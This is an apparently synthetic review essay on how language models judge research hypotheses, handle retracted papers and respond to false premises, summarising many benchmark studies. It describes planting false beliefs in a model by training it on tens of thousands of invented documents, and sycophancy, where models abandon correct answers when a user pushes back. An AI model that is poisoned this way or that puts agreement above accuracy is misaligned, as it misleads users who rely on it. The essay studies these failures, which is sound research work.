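Some evidence suggests that models have absorbed this optimism. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the research puzzles behind recent preprints and asked them to propose hypotheses. The human authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. The researchers suggest publication bias as one cause. However, a model that rarely proposes null results could still be good at recognising them.

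*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for each trial's probability of success, and compare the answers with the outcomes. The paper predicts that models will overestimate the failed trials' chances of success, but it doesn't run the experiment.

An even simpler experiment would be to tell the chatbot that half of the hypotheses failed. Laubrock tried something similar with six open models that had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. When the prompt stated a base rate, models with only pretraining adjusted their answers too little, while most of the post-trained versions adjusted them too much. This suggests that telling a chatbot how many hypotheses failed would reduce its tendency to answer "true", though it might also start rejecting good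 hypotheses.

A second explanation is that post-training makes chatbots agreeable, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because post-trained models don't generally lean towards "yes". Training on people's rankings does reward agreeableness, and Cicek and colleagues favour something like this explanation when they write of a predisposition to give "positive reinforcement".

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about simple inferences. If Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? (Yes.) If he might be there, is it true that he probably will be? (No.) The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. On questions worded positively, like these two, some of the results were:

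| Model | Right when the answer was "yes" | Right when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95% | 35% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 3% |

Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answers "yes" to almost every question. GPT-5.4-mini tends to answer "no", and Claude Opus 4.7 shows little tendency either way. When Hasan and colleagues included negated questions, such as "Is it false that...?", Opus 4.7 also tended to answer "no". It was right on 57% of the questions where the correct answer was "yes" and 82% of those where it was "no".

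Hasan and colleagues use the lower of these two accuracies as a model's overall score. A program that always gives the same answer scores zero, and a coin flip scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. If Cicek and colleagues had scored ChatGPT this way, their headline figure for GPT-5 mini would have been 16.4%.

People taking surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on nine tasks based on legal texts. A neutral prompt might ask whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other prompts asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the clause was valid, or on whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", 1,265 times out of 3,394 when the prompt was neutral. It gave the equivalent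 answer, "no", 2,145 times when the prompt asked for "yes" or "no". All five models shifted towards "no" in English, the opposite of acquiescence, but showed no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

The models apparently leaned towards rejecting the statement, whether that took a "no" or a "yes". This fits the counts better than Braun's conclusion that they lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. When GPT-4o was asked whether it disagreed, "no" meant accepting the first option, so it would have answered "no" 2,129 times if it had stuck to its neutral judgements. It did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Under either conclusion, these chatbots, which had ordinary post-training, became less inclined to agree when someone put a statement to them. However, the models are old, and legal clauses are very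 different from marketing hypotheses.

When Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate research ideas on a nine-point scale, the ratings clustered in the upper middle, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the models to use the extremes barely spread the ratings out. These results look like agreeableness, but they also found that models without post-training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than post-trained models. Post-training therefore can't be the whole reason that models expect effects.

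GPT-3.5 leaned towards "true" outside business research too. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, it recognised almost 90% of true statements in a test of basic facts but fewer than half of the false ones. This doesn't show which explanation is right, since a model could have learned from its training text that most statements are true, or learned to agree from people's ratings.

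A third possibility is that models look for confirmation. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to 29 people in 1960. Wason's participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and hear that both fit. But the rule was "any three increasing numbers". Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but breaks the suspected one.

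The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran each of these eleven set-ups through 80 games. In every set-up, the model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. GPT-4o tried about one triple that broke its guess for every four that fitted, and found the rule in 11% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about two for every three and found the rule in 73%. Prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

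Seeking confirmation was only part of what held the models back. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, even though a smaller proportion of its tests were rule-breaking. The bigger difficulty in applying these results to ChatGPT is that the puzzle measures which evidence a model chooses to collect. In the 719-hypothesis test, at least as Cicek and colleagues describe it, ChatGPT collected no evidence and just gave a verdict. A model that reasons first might fail similarly by thinking up only arguments for a hypothesis, but *Failing to Falsify* doesn't test for that.

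A manager could still borrow the remedy and ask the model for the best reasons a hypothesis might fail before asking for its verdict. This would probably produce more "false" answers, but it would help only if most of the extra ones were for unsupported hypotheses. Checking that would require measuring accuracy separately on supported and unsupported hypotheses.

The first of the three explanations is the most plausible because it assumes no special flaw in the chatbot and accounts for the size of its tendency to answer "true". But it remains a guess until someone changes the base rate and tests whether the answers change with it.

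### Whether the scores show a lack of understanding

Besides finding ChatGPT inaccurate, Cicek and colleagues conclude that it handles the language of research without grasping cause and effect. Their main evidence is that scores differed by type of hypothesis. A main-effect hypothesis is a claim that one thing affects another. A mediation hypothesis is about how it does so, for example that emotional advertising increases purchase intent by making people trust the brand. A moderation hypothesis is about when, for example that emotional advertising works better for perfume than for printers. ChatGPT was right in an average of 9.29 out of ten repetitions on mediation, 8.17 on main effects and 7.35 on moderation. The researchers infer that it can follow a simple causal chain but struggles with conditions and context.

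The same scores could arise if the original studies supported a different share of each type of hypothesis. If ChatGPT treated all three types alike, accepting 95.9% of supported hypotheses and rejecting 16.4% of unsupported ones, it would get these scores if the studies supported about 96% of the mediation hypotheses, 82% of the main effects and 72% of the moderation hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would get them with shares of 93%, 82% and 74%, and would appear to be good at causal chains and bad at context without understanding either.

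Such shares are believable. A test of moderation compares two differences, such as how much emotional advertising helps perfume and how much it helps printers, and each has its own random error. In a simple experiment with equal groups, detecting a gap between two effects takes four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. Moderation hypotheses should therefore fail to reach significance more often. Mediation hypotheses, however, often explain a paper's main finding, and a paper whose explanation failed is presumably hard to publish.

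The article doesn't give the share of supported hypotheses for each type, so its data can't rule out either account. It would be evidence of a specific weakness if ChatGPT did worse on moderation both among the supported hypotheses and among the unsupported ones. The researchers also say at one point that AI falters on "indirect effects", but a mediation hypothesis is a claim about an indirect effect, and ChatGPT did best on those.

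None of this shows that ChatGPT does understand marketing. The 80% simply isn't good evidence either way.

### Choosing between a real result and an altered one

Researchers can separate a model's ability to recognise false claims from its tendency to answer "true" by showing it a real and a false version of the same claim and asking which is real. The tendency makes both versions more acceptable, so the choice depends only on the difference in plausibility between them.

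Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench on this principle. Neuroscientists took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed each study's result substantially while keeping the text coherent. The test-taker had to pick the original. Language models averaged 81.4%, while 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. The human average rose only to 66.2% when the researchers limited it to the answers with the highest self-rated expertise.

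The researchers calculated how surprising each version was, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and took the less surprising version as the model's choice instead of asking it to answer in words. This avoids a bias towards whichever option comes first, which can affect two-way questions. When someone puts such a question to a chatbot in words, it helps to ask twice with the order swapped.

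BrainBench's results are compatible with the finding that ChatGPT misses 84% of unsupported hypotheses. On the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, an accuracy of 81.4% in a two-way choice corresponds to a d′ of about 1.26. A chatbot with that d′ and GPT-5 mini's low threshold for answering "true" would accept nearly 99% of true claims but reject only 16.4% of false ones. A model can therefore be better than experts at picking the real result from a pair and still accept most false claims when it judges them one at a time.

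The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts and found no sign of it. When they showed the models only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods, accuracy dropped a lot, so the models had been using the description of the experiment and not just spotting awkward wording. Chat versions of the models did worse than versions without chat training, perhaps because learning to converse interferes with the models' probabilities. This gives some support to those who blame post-training, although here it damaged the models' ability to tell true claims from false ones rather than changing their threshold for answering "true".

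*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models trained on scientific text written backwards that also excelled on BrainBench. People don't read that way, so these models probably don't do what a neuroscientist does, which is a reason not to read too much into the other models' success. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Still, pattern learning can evidently teach a model something about which results to expect, more than the 719-hypothesis test suggests.

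### Predicting results with newer models

More recent studies have mostly asked models to predict the outcomes of experiments, often ones that finished after the models' training data ended. Some of these studies have the same base-rate problem. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a program would be if it always predicted the most common kind of outcome. Because the papers are well known, a model may also have read about the results.

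In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) controlled for the base rate by design. They had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, and tested every change. Five recent models then predicted the new score for each change without seeing the result. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes, GPT-6 Astra for 76% and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, for 69%. Accuracy rose when the researchers excluded changes that had hardly any effect. The balance wasn't perfect, because many changes had the opposite effect to the one intended, but a model that always predicted an improvement could not have come close to 82%.

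Asking models to predict the size of an effect avoids true-or-false answers, but their predictions still need to be more accurate than a simple guess. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked how large the effects would be. The models had no web access, and the results became public only after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its average squared error was 0.021, in squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

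That last comparison is the closest these studies come to testing ChatGPT against a program that always answers "true". GPT-6 Astra's error was about 40% lower than that of the program that knew only the average, so the model must have been telling large effects from small ones. The comparison covers only 21 papers, and a few with unusual results account for much of the error. But older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also beat both simple guesses on the same papers.

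Earlier models were less consistent. Woike and co-authors compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 experts, but only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 was that bad at predicting behavioural research, its poor discrimination in the 2024 round of the 719-hypothesis test is unsurprising and is weak evidence about GPT-4, which was already available at the time.

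A model can also rank hypotheses well and still be too optimistic about them. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026) compares GPT-4's predictions with 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Someone who called every sizeable predicted effect "true" would have accepted too many hypotheses, even though GPT-4 ranked them well. Overestimation isn't universal, since the models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large changes.

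Results in the natural sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. These scores aren't comparable with BrainBench's 81.4%, because many of the questions asked for a number within a set range or an explanation in the model's own words, and the models did worse on these than on multiple choice. The experts' score is a better comparison. The best models scored slightly higher than the experts, but neither could answer the questions reliably.

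As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 719-hypothesis test on current models. Vivalt's results make it likely that GPT-6 Astra would discriminate better than GPT-5 mini did, but a better forecaster can still have a low threshold for answering "true", so its score on the unsupported hypotheses is hard to guess. A repeat would be cheap, and it should include equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, preferably from studies published after the model's training data ended, and report accuracy on each group separately. Pairing each real result with an altered version would show whether the remaining mistakes came from poor discrimination or from a tendency to answer "true".

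## Retracted findings that models still treat as sound

When a hypothesis fails, the same paper usually reports the failure, so a model trained on the paper has at least seen the result. A retraction is a separate, short notice that typically appears more than a year after the paper, when newspapers have already reported the finding and other scientists have cited it. Retractions are therefore a good test of whether a chatbot keeps up when a claim is withdrawn after people have written about it, and there are many of them. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 62,735 retracted papers in the October 2026 copy of a database maintained by Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research.

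### How the notice gets lost

A retracted finding appears many times in a model's training text, and its retraction much less often. Mohasel Arjomandi found that two years after a paper is retracted, scientists still cite it at roughly half the rate of comparable papers. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and found that only 5.4% mentioned the retraction.

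News and social media also give more attention to papers than to their retractions, at least for famous papers. Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, looked at 168 retracted papers that had attracted substantial attention. The original paper got more attention than its retraction notice in 156 cases and less in 12.

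*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that when training texts conflict, models favor the more frequent claim or the more trustworthy-looking source. A retracted paper from a good journal has its claims repeated more often than its retraction notice, and it looks more trustworthy.

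Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 40,000 invented documents that all treated some false fact as true, including mock academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The model often used the false fact in other tasks and defended it through four rounds of debate. Blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, held up less well. Retracted findings have usually passed peer review, so they tend to be plausible. But few are repeated in 40,000 documents, and real training text includes at least some documents that contradict them.

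Even a model that has seen a retraction notice has to connect it to the finding, and the original paper's wording doesn't show that it was withdrawn. Labels helped models identify corrections in an experiment on European Union law. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports giving five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asking which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When labels identified the original text and the official correction, they chose it 93% of the time.

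### Asking indirectly, then directly

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) studied 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles that were among those with the most attention online. In September 2024, they gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each article's title and abstract and asked it to rate the article's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a British one-to-four-star scale, 73% of the articles averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

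The researchers asked the model to rate each article's quality, not to say whether it had been retracted, so the result does not show that the model lacked information about the retractions. Thelwall told The Scientist, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that they left the question out "because that's not what a user would do". That is a fair reason, and a competent reviewer would mention a retraction without being asked. But a model could also have that information and still rate the article on its abstract alone.

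The researchers accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and these averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The low scores suggest that the label would have made a difference, but a notice contains no research to rate, which might be enough to explain them.

In a follow-up, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked a language model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the 610 replies were positive, describing the claim as true (44%), consistent with research (10%) or partly true (13%). Only 1% described it as false. The replies were more cautious about public health. For five claims, all ten replies expressed doubt, and three of those claims were about Covid-19.

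The study did not test claims from sound papers for comparison. ChatGPT might have accepted 66% of those too, or it might have accepted 95%, which would mean the retractions had some effect. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT was unaware of the retractions or generally tends to answer "true".

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had no access to the web. In 82% of cases, GPT-OSS 120B answered that the article had not been retracted. The figure was 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1.

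Retractions of highly cited papers should be the easiest to know about. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that these papers lose more of their citations after a retraction and that their retractions attract more attention online. Models probably do worse on obscure papers.

The models gave few correct answers, but all three recognised the same 14 articles as retracted. Independent guesses at the same rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 articles, so the models had evidently retained some information about those retractions from training. For the other articles, they often replied with some version of "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted." They apparently treated the lack of a retraction notice in the abstract as a sign that the article was sound.

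### "Not retracted" as the default answer

Thelwall also asked about 34,070 sound articles from eight journals, this time supplying the full text. The three models made only 55 false claims of retraction between them. That is 0.11% of about 49,000 usable answers. (Another 47,000 answers were missing or in the wrong format.)

So the models nearly always answer "no", whether or not it is correct. This is a sensible guess for a random paper. By January 2024, journals had retracted about 0.04% of the 107 million works in the citation data that Mohasel Arjomandi used. A program that always answered "no" would therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss every retracted paper.

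The models are a little better than that program. Taken together they said "yes" to 15% of the retracted articles, far more than 0.11%, though famous retractions and ordinary sound papers are not an even match. Applying these rates to two situations shows what an answer is worth:

| | Random paper | Paper with a 10% chance of being retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retraction before asking | 0.04% | 10% |
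| After the model answers "yes" | 5% | 94% |
| After the model answers "no" | 0.035% | 9% |

Even with so few false alarms, about 19 out of 20 "yes" answers about random papers would be wrong, because sound papers are so much more common. The user learns almost nothing from a "no" in either case.

The models' tendency to assume what is usually true also helps explain why they answered "true" to business hypotheses. If they were simply agreeing, they would answer "yes" when asked whether a paper has been retracted. They answered "no", which fits this tendency because most papers are not retracted.

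Asking models directly about retractions can make them less likely to treat retracted papers as sound. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which ones had been retracted. The list had 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt (a German researcher with a record number of retractions), 50 of his sound ones, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

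The question implies that some of the papers have been retracted, which may have made the chatbots more likely to say that a paper was. But that can't explain why they did worse on Boldt's sound papers than on his namesakes' papers. They had probably learned to associate Boldt with retractions without learning which of his papers were retracted.

### Right verdicts with invented reasons

When the models Thelwall tested did recognise a retraction, their detailed explanations were usually wrong. Gemma 3 correctly identified a superconductivity paper as retracted, but gave data fabrication as one of the reasons. The official notice instead says the paper misdescribed where the materials came from and how the researchers measured and processed the data, and mentions doubts about the electrical resistance data.

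A model invented an entire retraction notice for one sound mathematics article, with the wrong journal, accusations of plagiarism and a list of the papers supposedly copied. A reader could not tell it from an accurate account of a real retraction.

The models also were not working out from a paper's contents that it was bad. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear methodological errors, Gemma 3 reported some in at least 97% of each journal's articles, and the other two models reported them in most articles. If the models had inferred retractions from these errors, they would have declared almost every article retracted.

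People can know that a journal withdrew a paper without remembering why, so a wrong reason doesn't prove that the verdict was a guess. The agreement on 14 articles suggests that some of the verdicts weren't guesses. But a correct verdict shouldn't count as knowledge of the retraction if the same model would support a false verdict with equally detailed inventions. Readers also need to know why a paper was retracted to decide whether any of its findings are still usable.

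### When a retracted claim is true

Journals retract papers for many reasons that have little to do with whether the findings are true. Serghiou and colleagues studied 4,603 retracted research articles published from 2010 to 2015 and found that the most common reasons were duplicate publication (15%), fake peer review (13%) and plagiarism (9%). A plagiarised result may still be correct. Unreliable results were the leading reason only among the papers that had attracted a lot of attention.

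A claim can hold up even when the study behind it was flawed. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet because of problems with how the researchers had assigned participants to diets. The corrected analysis it published at the same time reached a similar conclusion about heart disease. A chatbot that says the diet protects the heart is not repeating a falsehood, but it should cite the corrected paper.

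Thelwall and colleagues left out articles that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, but they still couldn't establish that most of the 61 claims were false. One claim that was certainly false named *Acinonyx kurteni* as the earliest known cheetah. ChatGPT endorsed it, although the only fossil of this species was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

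ChatGPT accepted claims that had lost their original support two thirds of the time, but its error rate could be much lower, since some of those claims may still be true. A better reply about green coffee extract would say that the journal withdrew a study that reported weight loss, and then describe any other evidence.

### Checking online

The models in Thelwall's 2026 study could not look anything up, but tools that can search have often repeated retracted research too. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. None of these tools, which their makers advertise for research, mentioned a retraction.

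Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted recently. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. Some of the results were:

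| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The specialised research tools did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on databases that are updated too rarely. A tool could avoid a mistake in the overviews by failing to find the paper, so the second column makes some tools look more reliable than they were. The tests cover only free versions from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

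Whether a model handles a retracted paper properly seems to depend on whether the word "retracted" reaches it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay found that the academic search tool Undermind often handled a retracted paper properly if the paper's title in its database included "RETRACTED", and failed if it did not. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the general web at length, did well.

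Clear retraction labels may also explain a relatively good result for ChatGPT-4o. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked it which study had reached each of 93 conclusions, all from retracted stem-cell papers. It mentioned the retraction in about half the answers and didn't call any of 20 sound papers retracted. The researchers found the retracted papers by searching for "retracted" or "retraction" in titles, so these papers were probably labeled more clearly than most.

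Developers can add retraction data to their tools themselves. Consensus did so, using several sources. In a repeat test two months after the first, reported by MIT Technology Review, the tool cited five of the 21 retracted papers, down from 18. However, no retraction database is complete. Publishers mark retractions in different ways, and unmarked copies of papers remain on other websites.

Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking a chatbot's references against retraction records after it answers. This should work well when the answer cites the retracted paper, but it won't catch a model that repeats the finding from memory without a reference, or one that cites a seemingly sound review based partly on withdrawn work. About 2% of the 10.5 million biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi studied cite at least one retracted paper, and most of those papers carry no label themselves.

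### Removing a claim from a model

Another possibility is to make the model forget the claim through machine unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it stops giving certain answers. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried this on claims from several sets of papers, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claims themselves, it should have failed both sets.

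One method, gradient difference, changes the model's parameters θ in small steps:

θ′ = θ − η·w(r)·∇L(retain) + η·w(f)·∇L(forget)

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the listed answers a low probability, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the step size. The minus sign makes the answers worth keeping more likely, the plus sign makes the unwanted ones less likely, and the weights w(r) and w(f) balance these two aims. A second method, NPO with a retain objective, also makes the unwanted answers less likely while still training the model on the ones worth keeping.

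These are the shares of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, with results on a general knowledge test in the last row:

| Questions | OLMo, before | OLMo, gradient difference | Llama, before | Llama, gradient difference | Llama, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the forgetting | 88% | 45% | 85% | 68% | 33% |
| Same claims, different wording | 85% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 13% |
| Claims from related papers, to be kept | 87% | 86% | 84% | 85% | 66% |
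| General knowledge | 59% | 59% | 65% | 65% | 51% |

Gradient difference mostly taught the models to fail particular questions. NPO's effect on Llama carried over to the reworded questions, but the model also lost other scientific claims and much of its general knowledge. Its score of 13% is suspiciously low, because many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, and a model that had merely forgotten the claims should have scored higher by guessing. Llama may have learned to avoid the right answers, or to stop answering properly. Paul and colleagues tested only small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might respond differently.

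Making a model forget a retracted paper may be the wrong goal. A model that has forgotten the cheetah paper can't warn a student who has just found it, and deleting the Mediterranean diet claim would remove a finding that later analysis supported. Teaching the model that a journal retracted the paper, and why, would be more useful. The document training that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts might do this, though they did not try it on retractions. At 40,000 documents per fact, covering every retracted paper would take about 2.5 billion documents, so looking up a paper's status is far more practical.

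## Knowing that a claim is false versus saying so

A model that has retained nothing about a retraction can't warn anyone about it. In other cases, the model correctly says a claim is false when asked, but treats it as true when the prompt is worded differently. Here, a model knows that a claim is false if it reliably says so in answer to a neutral question. This definition doesn't require the model to have beliefs.

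### One falsehood in four prompts

Antibiotics kill bacteria and do nothing to the influenza virus. A user can bring the opposite claim into a conversation in several ways:

| Form | What the user writes | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Do antibiotics work against the flu virus? | No, they work against bacteria. |
| False premise | How many days of amoxicillin does it take to clear the flu virus? | It won't clear the virus, however long you take it. |
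| Confident assertion, after a correct "no" | That's wrong. Antibiotics kill viruses too. | They don't, and here is why. |
| Request | Write a leaflet telling patients to take leftover antibiotics for flu. | A refusal, or an offer to write an accurate leaflet. |

A model could get the first case right and the other three wrong, and each failure would mean something different. In the second case, the false premise is easy to overlook. The user wants a number of days, and "five to seven" is a normal course of amoxicillin, so a model can give that answer without connecting antibiotics with viruses. A model that reverses itself in the third case hasn't overlooked the truth, because it has just stated it. Writing the leaflet in the fourth case isn't always a mistake, since the user might be a teacher who wants a bad one for students to correct.

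Researchers often call all of these failures sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. The word fits the third case much better than the second.

GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT, was already sensitive to wording. AIhub describes a study in which it agreed with incorrect statements between 4.8% and 26% of the time, depending on the type of statement. It was more likely to agree with a false statement that began with "I think".

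A more recent test used each model's own judgments as the standard for what it knew. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, researchers asked several models to generate true and false statements about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, then to judge those statements in a separate conversation. The researchers then included the false statements in chat. Their account in Stuff (2026) mentions remarks that began "For me, I really love the scene where" and described a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted a scene they had earlier judged false. Claude resisted best, but no model was fully consistent. The design is good because it checks that a model can reject a statement before testing whether it will. However, the test didn't cover scientific claims, and agreeing with someone's mistaken memory of a film does little harm.

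### Twenty-five falsehoods put to a small model

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared several ways of introducing the same falsehood. They wrote five misleading prompts in Italian for each of 25 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France and that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system. They gave these prompts to Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English text.

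Minerva answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly:

| How the prompt introduced the falsehood | Wrong answers (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Took it for granted in a question | 18 |
| Appealed to consensus | 4 |
| Cited an invented source | 3 |
| Stated it openly before the question | 3 |
| Asked a leading question | 1 |

Minerva also answered all 20 control prompts, which had true premises, correctly. In the last four rows, the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, and Minerva gave the truth 89 times out of 100. So it evidently knew most of these facts. But when asked how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, it did not correct the mistake. A reply that gave London's population would still be accurate about London.

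The article states that all five versions ask the same question, but in its appendix, most of the prompts that took the falsehood for granted were about something else, such as a population or a date. The 18 errors could come from hiding the falsehood, from drawing attention to another topic, or from both. The two usually go together in ordinary conversation, so telling them apart matters more for explaining the errors than for the user. Six of the 25 prompts were about the disputed fact itself, for example "Who painted Caravaggio's Mona Lisa?" Results for those six would help to separate the two causes, but the appendix combines the results for all five versions of each fact.

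One of the facts is also doubtful. A prompt asks how many litres of blood the liver filters each day, and the researchers count this as a falsehood because they take the kidneys to be the right organ. But the liver filters blood too. That fact accounts for 4 of the 29 errors, more than any other.

Testing one model is enough to show that the gap can exist, but not how common it is. Minerva's 18 errors out of 25 are compatible with a true error rate of about 52% to 86% on prompts of this kind. Minerva also dates from 2024 and is far smaller than current chatbots, which may be better or worse at noticing false premises.

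### Reading the model's internal activity

Davide and Collovà also looked inside Minerva for signs of the correct answer. As the model processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. The Jacobian lens converts such a list into scores for the about 51,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which roughly indicate what the model is ready to output. For 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the correct name ranked in the top ten in at least one of the later layers.

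A high rank for "Paris" doesn't show that the model has detected a conflict between Paris and London. "Paris" would probably rank highly whenever a prompt mentions the capital of France, simply because the words often appear together.

The researchers then intervened. They erased the false name from the model's internal activity while it was writing, using

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h is the list of numbers at some layer, v is the direction that the lens associates with the false name (scaled to length 1), and h·v measures how far h points in that direction. Subtracting that part leaves the rest of h unchanged. When the false name was erased in the later layers, Minerva corrected itself on 11 of the 25 prompts and gave a worse answer on 3. Erasing a random direction, an unrelated word or the correct name produced no corrections, so the improvement didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

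The false name was therefore partly why the correct one was missing from the answer. But erasing "London" from the model's activity is much like deleting it from the prompt, which leaves a nearly neutral question about the capital of France. The experiment confirms that Minerva could answer such questions, but not that it recognised the falsehood and overrode its own judgement.

Two other measurements come closer to that. In one, the researchers trained a simple classifier on Minerva's internal activity for 640 prompts about other facts. At the best layer, it told true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. In the other, they compared 20 pairs of prompts like "I've rechecked the sums: 1 + 3 makes five. Do you confirm?" and the same prompt with "four". Inside the model, words such as "wrong" scored higher relative to words such as "right" when the prompt contained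 an error. Minerva seems to have had some information about which premises were false, although the classifier also wrongly flagged 4 of the 20 control prompts.

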